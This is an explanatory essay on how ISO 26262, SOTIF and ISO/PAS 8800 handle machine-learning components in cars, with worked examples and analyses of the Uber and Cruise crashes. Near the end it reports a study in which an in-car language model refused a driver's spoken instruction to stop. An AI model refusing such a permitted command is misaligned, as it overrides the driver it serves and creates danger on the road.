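Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 against the needs of machine learning. It tailors the requirements of ISO 26262 Parts 4 and 6, but it is informative, so developers aren't obliged to follow it.

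Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. About 40 percent didn't apply to a trained model. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through a program step by step. Some worked unchanged, including fault injection, which can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random, and tests at the boundaries of the permitted input.

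*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines the requirements of Part 6 in more detail. One requirement is that source code comply with its design specification and the coding guidelines. A network's source code can fully comply with the guidelines even if the network's weights cause it to fail to detect any cyclists.

Salay and colleagues recommended stating the intent of each technique instead of prescribing the technique itself. O'Brien, who assesses automotive systems for the certification company exida, lists several such intents. The last column of the table gives possible ways for developers to achieve them for a network.

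| Technique | Intent | Possible substitute for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | Confirm that the software fulfils every requirement | Trace each requirement to data and test results |
| Code coverage analysis | Find missing requirements and unintended functions | Check which road conditions the training and test data cover |
| Statement and branch testing | Execute every line at least once, to avoid surprises in operation | Test rare conditions and combinations deliberately |
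| Unit testing | Confirm that the building blocks work | Test the arithmetic of each layer, and the trained network as a whole |

Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it may no longer show how thoroughly the network has been tested. A simple network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so processing a single photograph of an empty road can execute every line of its code. Coverage is then 100 percent, even though nobody has tested whether the network recognises a pedestrian. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) names code inspection and structural coverage as practices that need special treatment if a network counts as a software unit.

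It is unclear which part of a trained network counts as a software unit, which ISO 26262 defines as the smallest component that engineers can test on its own. The unit could be an artificial neuron, a layer of neurons or the entire network. Engineers can execute a single neuron separately, but usually no requirement specifies what it should compute, so a test has no expected result. They can check that a layer's code multiplies and adds correctly, but this doesn't show that the layer's weights are good. Only the whole network has a requirement such as finding pedestrians within 50 m, and a failed test doesn't show which part of the network is responsible.

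Salay and colleagues saw the greatest difficulty in end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. They argued that the unit level "no longer exists" in these networks. Even if engineers find a group of neurons that recognises lane markings, retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily. For this reason, they advised against end-to-end networks in ISO 26262. Developers still build them, and Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks.

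A reasonable solution is to treat the code and the weights separately. The code that executes a layer is an ordinary unit with an exact expected result, so unit tests can find faults in it. The trained network is a larger unit that needs statistical tests, which mainly reveal insufficiencies. Hawkins lists test methods from ISO 26262 that ISO/PAS 8800 reuses for AI components, including grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience.

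It is less clear how much of this companies do in practice. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers and found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but that organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. O'Brien reports no agreement yet on how to show that a developer has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level.

### A battery-charge estimator

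The battery-charge estimator in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar, so ISO 21448 doesn't apply to it. If its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues pair the network with a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262, while the network follows ISO/PAS 8800. The network needs no safety requirements of its own only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of network failure. This monitor can't, so the network must still meet safety requirements for some failures, such as an estimate that stays stuck at a plausible value.

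The researchers took an existing network that reads voltage, current and temperature and makes each estimate from 300 successive measurements. They held a single bit in one of the three inputs at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge, then compared the new estimates with the originals. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature, even though bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most.

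The effect also depended on the battery's charge. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimates changed substantially only below about 44 percent charge. The network receives voltage on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 64-bit format, 0.8 already has a 1 in that position, so the fault changes nothing, but 0.4 has a 0 there, and the fault turns it into 1.6. A hardware fault can therefore have no effect until a particular condition exposes it, much like an insufficiency.

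A simple range check would catch the value of 1.6 but miss a high exponent bit stuck at 0, which can turn 0.8 into practically zero, a value within the permitted range. The researchers conclude that the monitor must detect such faults, but they haven't yet tested it. They also used only one network, trained on six discharge cycles and suited to room temperature, and set no limit above which an estimation error becomes dangerous.

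The experiment tests how the network responds to faulty inputs, not whether it was well trained. If the same network gave poor estimates at −20 °C because its training data was collected at room temperature, that would be an insufficiency rather than a fault in the classic sense, and would come under ISO/PAS 8800.

### A perception component without an integrity level

The opposite problem arises when a developer relies too heavily on ISO 26262. That standard rates a hazardous event by its severity (S), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure, E), and how easily people can avoid the harm (controllability, C). Together, these ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

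Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm derived the requirements discussed earlier from an analysis of a level 2 car with hands-free driving. In their scenario, the perception component places the car on a motorway when it is actually on a road next to it. The car offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

They rated the event S2, E2 and C2: severe injuries, low exposure and normally controllable. These are the ratings for S2:

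| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| E2 | QM | QM | A |
| E3 | QM | A | B |
| E4 | A | B | C |

The result under ISO 26262 is therefore QM. The SOTIF analysis uses the same severity and controllability ratings, but whenever both are above zero, the developer has to assess the remaining risk, even if the situation is rare. A component that needs no ASIL can thus still require a full SOTIF analysis, and ISO/PAS 8800 then applies to its AI.

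An ASIL determines how strictly developers must guard against malfunctions. It doesn't measure how often a network confuses two neighbouring roads without malfunctioning. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that the cause of this confusion is a hidden problem in what the network learned, which careful programming alone wouldn't remove.

The case shows how a dangerous error can arise, but not how large the risk is. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptable limit and reported no measured error rate. Their QM rating is also weakly supported, because it relies on the driver's responsibility to activate the function only where permitted, yet they argue that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. If the event were rated difficult to control (C3), the same table would give ASIL A, and the component would need stricter protection against faults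 as well as a SOTIF analysis.

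## Where the split between specification and performance becomes ambiguous

For a rule-based planner, engineers can usually tell whether a danger comes from the requirements or from the software. For a detector that learned from labelled images, the answer can depend on what they count as the specification. The case against the split has three premises:

1. To tell the two kinds apart, engineers need a specification that is independent of the implementation.
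2. For a learned component, the training data do part of the specifying.
3. The training data also determine what the network can do, so they are part of the implementation.

If all three are true, a gap in the data is a gap in both the specification and the implementation, and either label fits.

### An independent specification

ISO defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". By that definition alone, no functionality could be intended but unspecified. ISO therefore defines a specification insufficiency by whether the specification contributes to hazardous behaviour, which is a criterion outside the specification's text.

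*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people implicitly intend and what engineers explicitly specify. It attributes the gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. All three apply to a driverless car in a city, because nobody can list everything it will meet and there is no driver to interpret situations missing from the list.

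A performance insufficiency must also be judged against a standard independent of the network. If the specification only described what the network does, the network could never fall short of it. The first premise is therefore sound, but it doesn't require a finished specification before training starts. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) points out that some of the properties a network needs may become apparent only during testing and operation. If engineers add a requirement to recognise people wearing reflective strips after a failed test, that requirement is still independent of the network because the next network can fail it.

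### Training data as a specification

Engineers train networks to find pedestrians partly because they can't write down what a pedestrian looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki) tries to describe one with the rule that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian. This rule leaves out people in wheelchairs, people with one arm and people whose heads are hidden. It also relies on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall excludes some objects but doesn't identify any pedestrians.

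Examples fill this gap. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the selected datasets an "implicit specification" and treats what they leave out as a form of specification insufficiency. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may not be representative, while a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases.

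If the training set were literally the whole specification, it would state the correct output for each training image and permit any output for every other image. A program that memorised the training images and reported an empty road for all others would fully meet that specification. Because a car on a real road never encounters an exact copy of a training image, every miss there would be a specification insufficiency, and almost nothing would count as a performance insufficiency.

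The second premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. The written requirement uses the word "pedestrian", and the images and labels determine whether that word covers unclear cases, such as a person sitting on a suitcase.

### The same remedy for both kinds

In conventional software, correcting a requirement and improving the program that implements it are separate tasks. With a learned component, engineers may do both by adding images and retraining. If a detector misses people sitting on suitcases, 1,000 labelled examples both specify that such people count as pedestrians and train the network to recognise them.

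Adding training images can't always separate a specification insufficiency from a performance insufficiency. If the extra images don't help, the limit probably lies in the network or the camera. If they do help, the original data may have left the specification incomplete or given the network too little training, and the experiment gives the same result in both cases.

The same overlap between specification and performance appears in the literature. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists gaps in the data as specification insufficiencies, but gives a network's unpredictable reaction to previously unseen events as an example of a performance insufficiency. If no training image shows a person on a suitcase and the network reacts unpredictably to one, the problem fits both categories.

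The third premise is therefore also true, and the argument holds for data gaps that no written requirement covers. The more data gaps engineers can cover with written requirements, the less the argument undermines the split between specification and performance.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki contrast two requirements. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they think engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and implement it with conventional programs and suitable sensors. The obstacle requirement is stricter because it covers pedestrians and all other obstacles. Under it, failing to detect a person on a suitcase in the lane would clearly be a performance insufficiency.

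This objection removes many ambiguous cases, but not all. A car that brakes for every obstacle may brake hard for a plastic bag, so somebody has to decide which objects don't matter. A person on the pavement who is about to step out isn't yet an obstacle in the lane. Salay and Czarnecki also mention unavoidable collisions, in which the car has to identify which of two obstacles is a person.

Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the output. If F is the detector, I an image and g the change, the requirement is

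F(g(I)) = F(I).

For example, g could add reflective strips to a pedestrian's clothes. A detector that finds the person without the strips must also find them with the strips. Engineers can test this without defining "pedestrian", and a detector that fails has a performance insufficiency. But they have to think of the strips first, and the test doesn't catch a detector that misses the person in both images.

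Partial specifications can also be wrong. In ISO's 2019 example of the skateboarder, the software rejected a correct detection because of an insufficient partial specification, the assumption that pedestrians don't move that fast.

Even so, a specification makes a large difference to testing. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the software methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them. By this weighting, only 52 percent of the testing methods remain applicable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the implementation, compared with 97 percent when there is a specification but engineers can't interpret the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and add separate requirements for the data.

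### Derived requirements

ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, so the specification can include a requirement that the training data contain people on scooters. The dataset is then something a team builds to meet that requirement, much like a program. ISO takes this approach in the dataset life cycle of ISO/PAS 8800.

This gives a clear answer wherever such requirements exist. The specification is insufficient if no requirement called for scooter data. If one did and the team didn't collect the data, the specification is sound and the network lacks a capability it should have. But annotators make many decisions that no requirement covers, and for those the labels are the only record of what the detector should do.

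If derived requirements count as part of the specification, a critic can say after any miss that a better analysis would have produced a requirement to prevent it. That would turn every performance insufficiency into a specification insufficiency. To avoid this, anyone who blames the specification should have to identify both the document that lacked the requirement and the information from which engineers could have derived it at the time.

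### An animal missing from the training data

The earlier example of a training dataset without a certain kind of animal comes from UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classes the shortcoming as a specification insufficiency. The missing images alone don't justify that label, as five possible histories of a detector that misses a moose show:

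| What the developer wrote and collected | Kind of insufficiency |
|---|---|
| The vehicle specification mentions only people and vehicles | Specification |
| The vehicle specification includes large animals, but the dataset requirements list only deer and wild boar | Specification, in a derived requirement |
| The dataset requirements list moose, but the team found no images | Performance |
| The dataset contains many moose, but the network still misses them | Performance |
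| The vehicle specification includes large animals, and nobody wrote dataset requirements | Either |

UL Solutions attributes the incomplete dataset to "insufficient specification", so its example belongs in one of the first two rows and the label is correct. In the last row, a car that met its vehicle specification would brake for the moose, which suggests a performance insufficiency of the detector. But only the dataset described in detail what the detector should find, and it didn't include moose.

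### A miss within the permitted 1 percent

Suppose a detector meets its requirement to recognise 99 percent of pedestrians, but a car hits one of the people it misses. The danger remained even though the requirement was met, so the counterfactual test points to the specification. Yet the detector failed to recognise a person, which looks like a limit of capability.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* separates two requirements that are easy to confuse here. The first is a contract for each individual input i:

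A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

A pedestrian detector can be specified in two parts. The first is a contract. If the input i satisfies the assumptions A, such as a pedestrian within 50 m, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G, such as reporting that pedestrian. The second is an acceptance criterion, which sets how often the detector must fulfil the contract, for example 99 percent of the time. A detector that meets this criterion can still miss a pedestrian within 50 m. The miss violates the guarantee, so it is evidence of a performance insufficiency, but the developer accepted some misses in advance. Whether 99 percent was acceptable is a question about the specification.

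The distribution of the missed 1 percent also matters. If 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs, a detector can miss all of them, find everyone else and still reach 99 percent. A requirement that permits this is insufficient, however low the overall miss rate. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* mentions two additions that would help: a limit on successive errors and an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

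Such additions require more testing. At 95 percent confidence, testing one group takes 299 error-free encounters, so testing 20 groups takes 5,980, and some of the groups will be hard to find.

The 99 percent figure is also incomplete unless the requirement states the conditions under which it applies. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night. On a test set with 10 percent night scenes, it finds 99.05 percent and passes. On roads where 40 percent of encounters happen at night, it finds only 97.7 percent. If the requirement doesn't specify the mix of day and night, the carmaker can call this a performance insufficiency and the supplier can call it a specification insufficiency, and both can support their view with a correct calculation.

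### A labelling rule that leaves out scooters

Suppose a labelling guide defines pedestrians as people who are walking or standing, and cyclists as people on bicycles. It doesn't cover electric scooter riders, so the annotators leave them unlabelled and the network learns to treat them as background.

This is one of the clearest specification insufficiencies in a learned component. The guide is a written rule that applies to any number of images and does not depend on the network, and a network that followed it perfectly would still be dangerous. It is the same mistake as using Salay and Czarnecki's description of an upright person as a full definition of a pedestrian.

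If the labeling guide includes scooter riders but tired annotators overlook half of them, the rule is sound, and the network's poor recognition of riders is a performance insufficiency caused by bad labels. The case is ambiguous when the guide has no rule and some annotators label riders while others don't. If they label half of the riders at random, a network that reproduces the labels as well as possible will give a typical rider a confidence score of about 0.5. A threshold that engineers probably chose for other reasons then determines whether the rider reaches the object list.

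The usual tests may not reveal this, because the test labels often follow the same guide. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians and 200 unlabelled scooter riders. One detector finds 9,900 of the pedestrians, ignores the riders and reports 100 objects that don't exist, so its precision is 99.0 percent. A second detector differs only in finding all 200 riders. The test counts these as false detections, which lowers its precision to 97.1 percent. An engineer who chose by precision would pick the first detector, which is more dangerous because it misses every rider.

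### A known limit in the intended behaviour

ISO allows the intended behaviour to account for the technology's inherent limits. Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h at night with a camera system that recognises pedestrians only up to 30 m away. With the braking values from the earlier pedestrian example, the car needs about 35 m to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian at about 33 km/h. The camera's limited range is a performance insufficiency.

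The developer now adds a sentence to the specification: "At night, the car reacts to pedestrians within 30 m." The car meets this specification and still hits the pedestrian. The same shortcoming has therefore become a specification insufficiency, although the car has not changed.

An ISO note says that the intended behaviour may differ from what the driver expects, but describes it as "not representing unreasonable risk". Writing a known limit into the specification is therefore legitimate only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer also restricts the car to 70 km/h at night, it can stop within 27.5 m and the limit no longer causes the collision. Without the speed restriction, documenting the limit does not reduce the risk.

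The ODD has a similar loophole, because according to another of ISO's notes it can include the system's own sensing capabilities. In the extreme case, a developer could specify that the car works only where its detector recognises every pedestrian. Every miss would then lie outside the ODD, so none could count against the detector. An ODD condition is useful only if the car or its operator can check it without already knowing whether the detector has failed. For example, they can check this way whether it is dark, but not whether the detector can recognise every pedestrian.

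### Carmakers and suppliers

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's object detector example, a detection range poorly chosen for the ODD is a specification insufficiency, and a detection rate that is too low is a performance insufficiency. When one company builds the detector and another builds the car, the same shortcoming can be both.

Suppose a carmaker buys a detector specified to recognise pedestrians up to 25 m away and installs it in a car that needs 27.5 m to stop. The detector meets the supplier's specification, so the supplier sees a specification insufficiency. The carmaker's specification requires the car to stop in time, so the carmaker sees a performance insufficiency in a purchased part whose range is too short. Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different specifications. The classification depends on who was responsible for checking the detector's range against the car's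 stopping distance.

The question is harder if the supplier developed the detector before it had a customer. ISO 21448 has a section on such "out of context" elements. The supplier has to make assumptions about how others will use the detector, for example that the camera sits between 1.2 and 1.6 m above the road. If a carmaker mounts the camera at 2.2 m in a van and the detector misses a child, the assumption A in the contract A ⇒ G is false. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the supplier has kept the contract even if the detector recognises nobody.

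That puts the burden on the carmaker, provided the supplier stated the assumption. If the supplier trained the network only on images from cars and never mentioned camera height, the assumption exists only in the data, and the carmaker could reasonably argue that the supplier's specification was incomplete.

### Driving models and in-car language models

End-to-end driving models produce no object list, so there are no requirements for its contents, and the whole network is a single large element. The split between specification and performance still applies to that element, but it gives less guidance. Every collision with a pedestrian violates the requirement not to hit pedestrians, so nearly every dangerous error counts as a performance insufficiency. Engineers can't tell from this classification whether the network failed to recognise the person or chose a bad path.

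Training data can contradict the written specification. If a developer trains a driving model on recordings of human drivers who often roll through stop signs, the model may learn to do the same. Its behavior then matches its training data but violates a written requirement to stop. The written requirement should take precedence because the developer chose it deliberately.

Language models add another difficulty. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tests Talk2Drive, an open-source program that lets a driver control a car by voice. One model transcribes the speech, a language model interprets it, and the program converts the answer into a command for the car. The paper compares four language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 30 spoken commands for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Response times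 ranged from less than 0.1 seconds for some models to many seconds for others.

The three-second delay is easy to classify as a performance insufficiency because it comes from the speed of the computers and the model. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 m in that time. The refusal is harder to classify. For a carmaker that requires the car to stop on command, it is a performance insufficiency. But the company that trained the model for general use never had that requirement, and may have trained it to refuse requests that seem risky. From that company's point of view, the model may have behaved as intended in a situation that nobody specified.

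The carmaker can't inspect or change the training data either, as Feakins and colleagues emphasise. It can give the model written instructions, which is one way to carry out the "value specification" that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests. Unlike most specifications, these instructions are also input to the model and change its behaviour. Rewording them alters both the requirement and the implementation, so the two are no longer independent. The carmaker can restore that independence by testing the model and its instructions against a separate list of requirements, such as "The car stops within a set time after the driver says stop". It could also have a simple program recognise the word "stop" without the language model.

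The experiment shows that such failures occur, but not how often, and newer models have since replaced all four.

### Keeping, doubling or replacing the labels

One response is to keep the split and accept some unclear cases, mainly because specification and performance insufficiencies need different work from different people. Burton and colleagues describe a responsibility gap, in which people contributed to an accident but had too little control to deserve blame, and a liability gap, in which victims bear the cost. They don't discuss ISO's two labels, but a record of who wrote, checked and met each requirement could make both gaps smaller. Developers would lose part of that record if they stopped asking whether a requirement was missing.

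Keeping the split also makes it clear that a network still needs a specification, even though it learns its task from examples. Burton and colleagues argue that learning from examples only moves the problem, because the developer now has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a network rates an object as a pedestrian with 83 percent probability, then in the next, almost identical video frame as a pedestrian with 26 percent and a road sign with 67 percent. Calling this wrong requires some idea of what the network was supposed to do.

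Another option is to record both labels. ISO's definitions don't exclude this, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* states that failures during operation can be due to both kinds. For the carmaker and supplier who disagree about 25 m, recording both is more accurate than a forced choice, but each company can then wait for the other to act. Two labels are useful only if each names the document to be changed and the person who has to change it.

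A more radical option is to sort problems by where the uncertainty lies. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes uncertainty about the task and its surroundings, the data, and the model. The missing moose would then be a data problem, without anyone having to decide whether data are specification or implementation. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* similarly treats uncertainty in the specification, the performance and the safety argument as a matter of degree.

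This approach helps by showing engineers how far they can trust their numbers. They can measure how often small changes in an image cause a miss and give a confidence interval, but they can't put a meaningful interval on the chance that their understanding of "pedestrian" is incomplete. For that problem, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests requiring the car to detect all obstacles, whether human or not, or restricting where it operates. But the new categories overlap too. If the data contain no moose because nobody thought of them, the uncertainty concerns both the surroundings and the data. Engineers also can't tell from the categories who should act.

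Developers can also sort insufficiencies by root cause, as ISO/PAS 8800 does. Its published scope doesn't mention the split between specification and performance. A root cause such as "annotators received no rule for scooters" leads directly to a repair, while ISO 21448's labels alone do not. However, engineers often need experiments to find the root cause, and before a failure occurs they can only list possible ones.

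These schemes are compatible because engineers need both the root cause, to repair the network, and an estimate of the uncertainty, to judge the evidence. The split between specification and performance is most useful between companies or teams that agree on written requirements, and least useful inside a training process that has none. There, arguing about how to classify a failure is less productive than writing the missing requirement. Once the requirements define scooter riders as pedestrians, for example, later failures to detect them are much easier to classify.

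### What the label changes in practice

Suppose a carmaker's test cars repeatedly fail to brake for scooter riders. The supplier's contract requires its detector to find 99 percent of "pedestrians", and the detector reaches 99.0 percent on the agreed test set. The supplier's labelling guide doesn't mention scooters. The two companies could describe the problem in three ways:

| Diagnosis | Who acts first | What they change | Evidence that the other side should ask for |
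|---|---|---|---|
| The contract doesn't define "pedestrian" (specification) | Carmaker | The contract, to include scooter riders | A review of road users in the ODD, and a reason for each one left out |
| The labelling guide omits scooters (specification, in a derived requirement) | Supplier | The guide, then the labels and the network | A trace from the contract to the guide, and a second check of a sample of labels |
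| The network doesn't recognise people well enough (performance) | Supplier | The network, its training or the camera | Test results on representative recordings |

The types of evidence largely follow *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which calls for separate arguments about the requirements, the data, the design and the test results. The carmaker will probably have to pay for the additional work if the fault was in the contract, and the supplier probably will if it was in the supplier's guide or network.

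A wrong diagnosis can also hide the danger. Suppose the companies choose the third row, and the supplier trains a larger network on the old labels. Its score on the old test set rises from 99.0 to 99.5 percent. Both companies could regard this as success, but the new network still fails to detect every scooter rider, because riders are not labeled as people to detect in either the training data or the test data.

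Mistaking a performance insufficiency for a specification insufficiency is easier to discover than the reverse. Suppose the companies correct the contract, the guide and the labels, but the problem is that distant riders cover too few pixels. The new test set includes riders, so testing shows that the network still misses them, and the supplier knows it has to improve the network or the camera. When the evidence doesn't show which kind of insufficiency is present, it is therefore safer to check the specification first.

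## Applying the split to real crashes and recalls

After a crash, the public usually learns what the car did and what the company changed, but not what the engineers had required of the system. The labels "specification" and "performance" in the following cases are therefore inferences from the published facts, not the investigators' findings.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the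 system because she was distracted by her phone. NTSB found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure.

The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The recorded data don't show how much the bicycle or the darkness contributed. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, since its operators trained for jaywalking pedestrians and told investigators they routinely encountered them. In ISO's scheme this was a known scenario, and Uber's engineers had enough information to write a requirement for it.

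The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end. The output insufficiency was a wrong class and a wrong predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
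| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it never identified the pedestrian as crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

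The crash combined at least five insufficiencies:

| Insufficiency | Kind | Uber's change |
|---|---|---|
| Software never classified her as a pedestrian | Performance or specification | New software version |
| Software discarded an object's history when its class changed | Specification | Keeps the history |
| Software assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Specification | Includes jaywalking as a possible goal |
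| System suppressed braking, and didn't brake hard merely to reduce the impact | Specification | Brakes hard at once in both cases |
| Nothing alerted an operator who looked away | Specification | Camera with a warning sound, and a second operator |

The first row is hard to classify. The NTSB attributes the missing classification to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which suggests a specification insufficiency. But it also says the software could predict a crossing path for someone away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. If the pedestrian class was available away from crosswalks, the software failed to assign it, which is a performance insufficiency.

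The last row concerns indirect misuse, because the operator's inattention didn't change how the car drove. The misuse was foreseeable because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018.

The new rules for history, jaywalking and braking support the specification labels, but they don't show how much each insufficiency contributed. A rough calculation from NTSB's data suggests that braking during the suppressed second would not have prevented the crash, and that the system would have had to recognise the woman's path earlier. When suppression began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² per second. If the car had braked immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s²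 per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. Both figures ignore brake delay.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and braked in time to prevent the collision, which suggests that sensor range was not the problem. But the simulation tested several changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better classification. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. A lower speed helps with either kind of insufficiency, so this change isn't evidence for one over the other.

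The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. This left the operator, who was looking at her phone, as the only backup. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. If it had been switched on, the weaknesses of Uber's software might have been multiple-point insufficiencies.

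### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped, then about a twentieth of a second later started to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that developers need to account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects, but doesn't divide the insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance. The car behaved hazardously twice, so the collision and the dragging need separate analyses.

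The triggering condition for the collision was a pedestrian whom another car threw into the Cruise car's lane. About two seconds before the other car hit her, the software had predicted paths for the two that could intersect, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them. It then tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command half a second later.

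According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. Koopman's timeline shows that this was true only until about two seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

The failure to consider a collision between two other road users looks like a specification insufficiency, because the software had the necessary predictions but apparently no task that used them to anticipate such a collision. Losing track of the woman looks like a performance insufficiency. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track her, which would make the loss an inherent limit of the technology, but Koopman points out that the sensors still showed her.

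Another specification insufficiency had affected the Cruise car a few seconds earlier. Its design allowed it to accelerate towards someone in a crosswalk, where California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down or take other action to protect the pedestrian. While the woman was crossing the car's own lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned component predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right, so a more accurate network would have made no difference.

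Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the condition for the dragging as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. This may be too narrow, because remote staff at first saw the woman on the bonnet, and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on it before the car ran over her. If Cruise tested its repair only with people already lying on the road, it could have missed part of the problem.

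In the Cruise robotaxi crash, the output insufficiency was that the software reported a side collision although the front of the car had hit the pedestrian. The car's body hid much of her from the lidars, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors that Exponent found, one about the woman's location and one about the car's own position. The car stopped only after the trapped woman had caused a wheel to spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 m.

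The false report of a side collision was a performance insufficiency by the counterfactual test. Cruise's software was meant to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision, and Cruise regarded staying put as the right response here. Koopman also objects to the design, because the car moved by itself after hitting an object that its software treated as a possible vulnerable road user, instead of waiting for remote staff, who connected within five seconds. This is a specification insufficiency, because a single wrong classification was enough to set the car in motion. A rule to wait would have prevented the dragging despite the error.

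Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless units and updated the part that detects collisions. It reported that a car with the update would have stayed where it was. The filing doesn't specify whether the update improved the classification or changed the rule for pulling over, so the repair supports neither label. The filing also doesn't address the late braking, so someone who knew the crash only from the recall would overlook the insufficiencies that led to the first impact.

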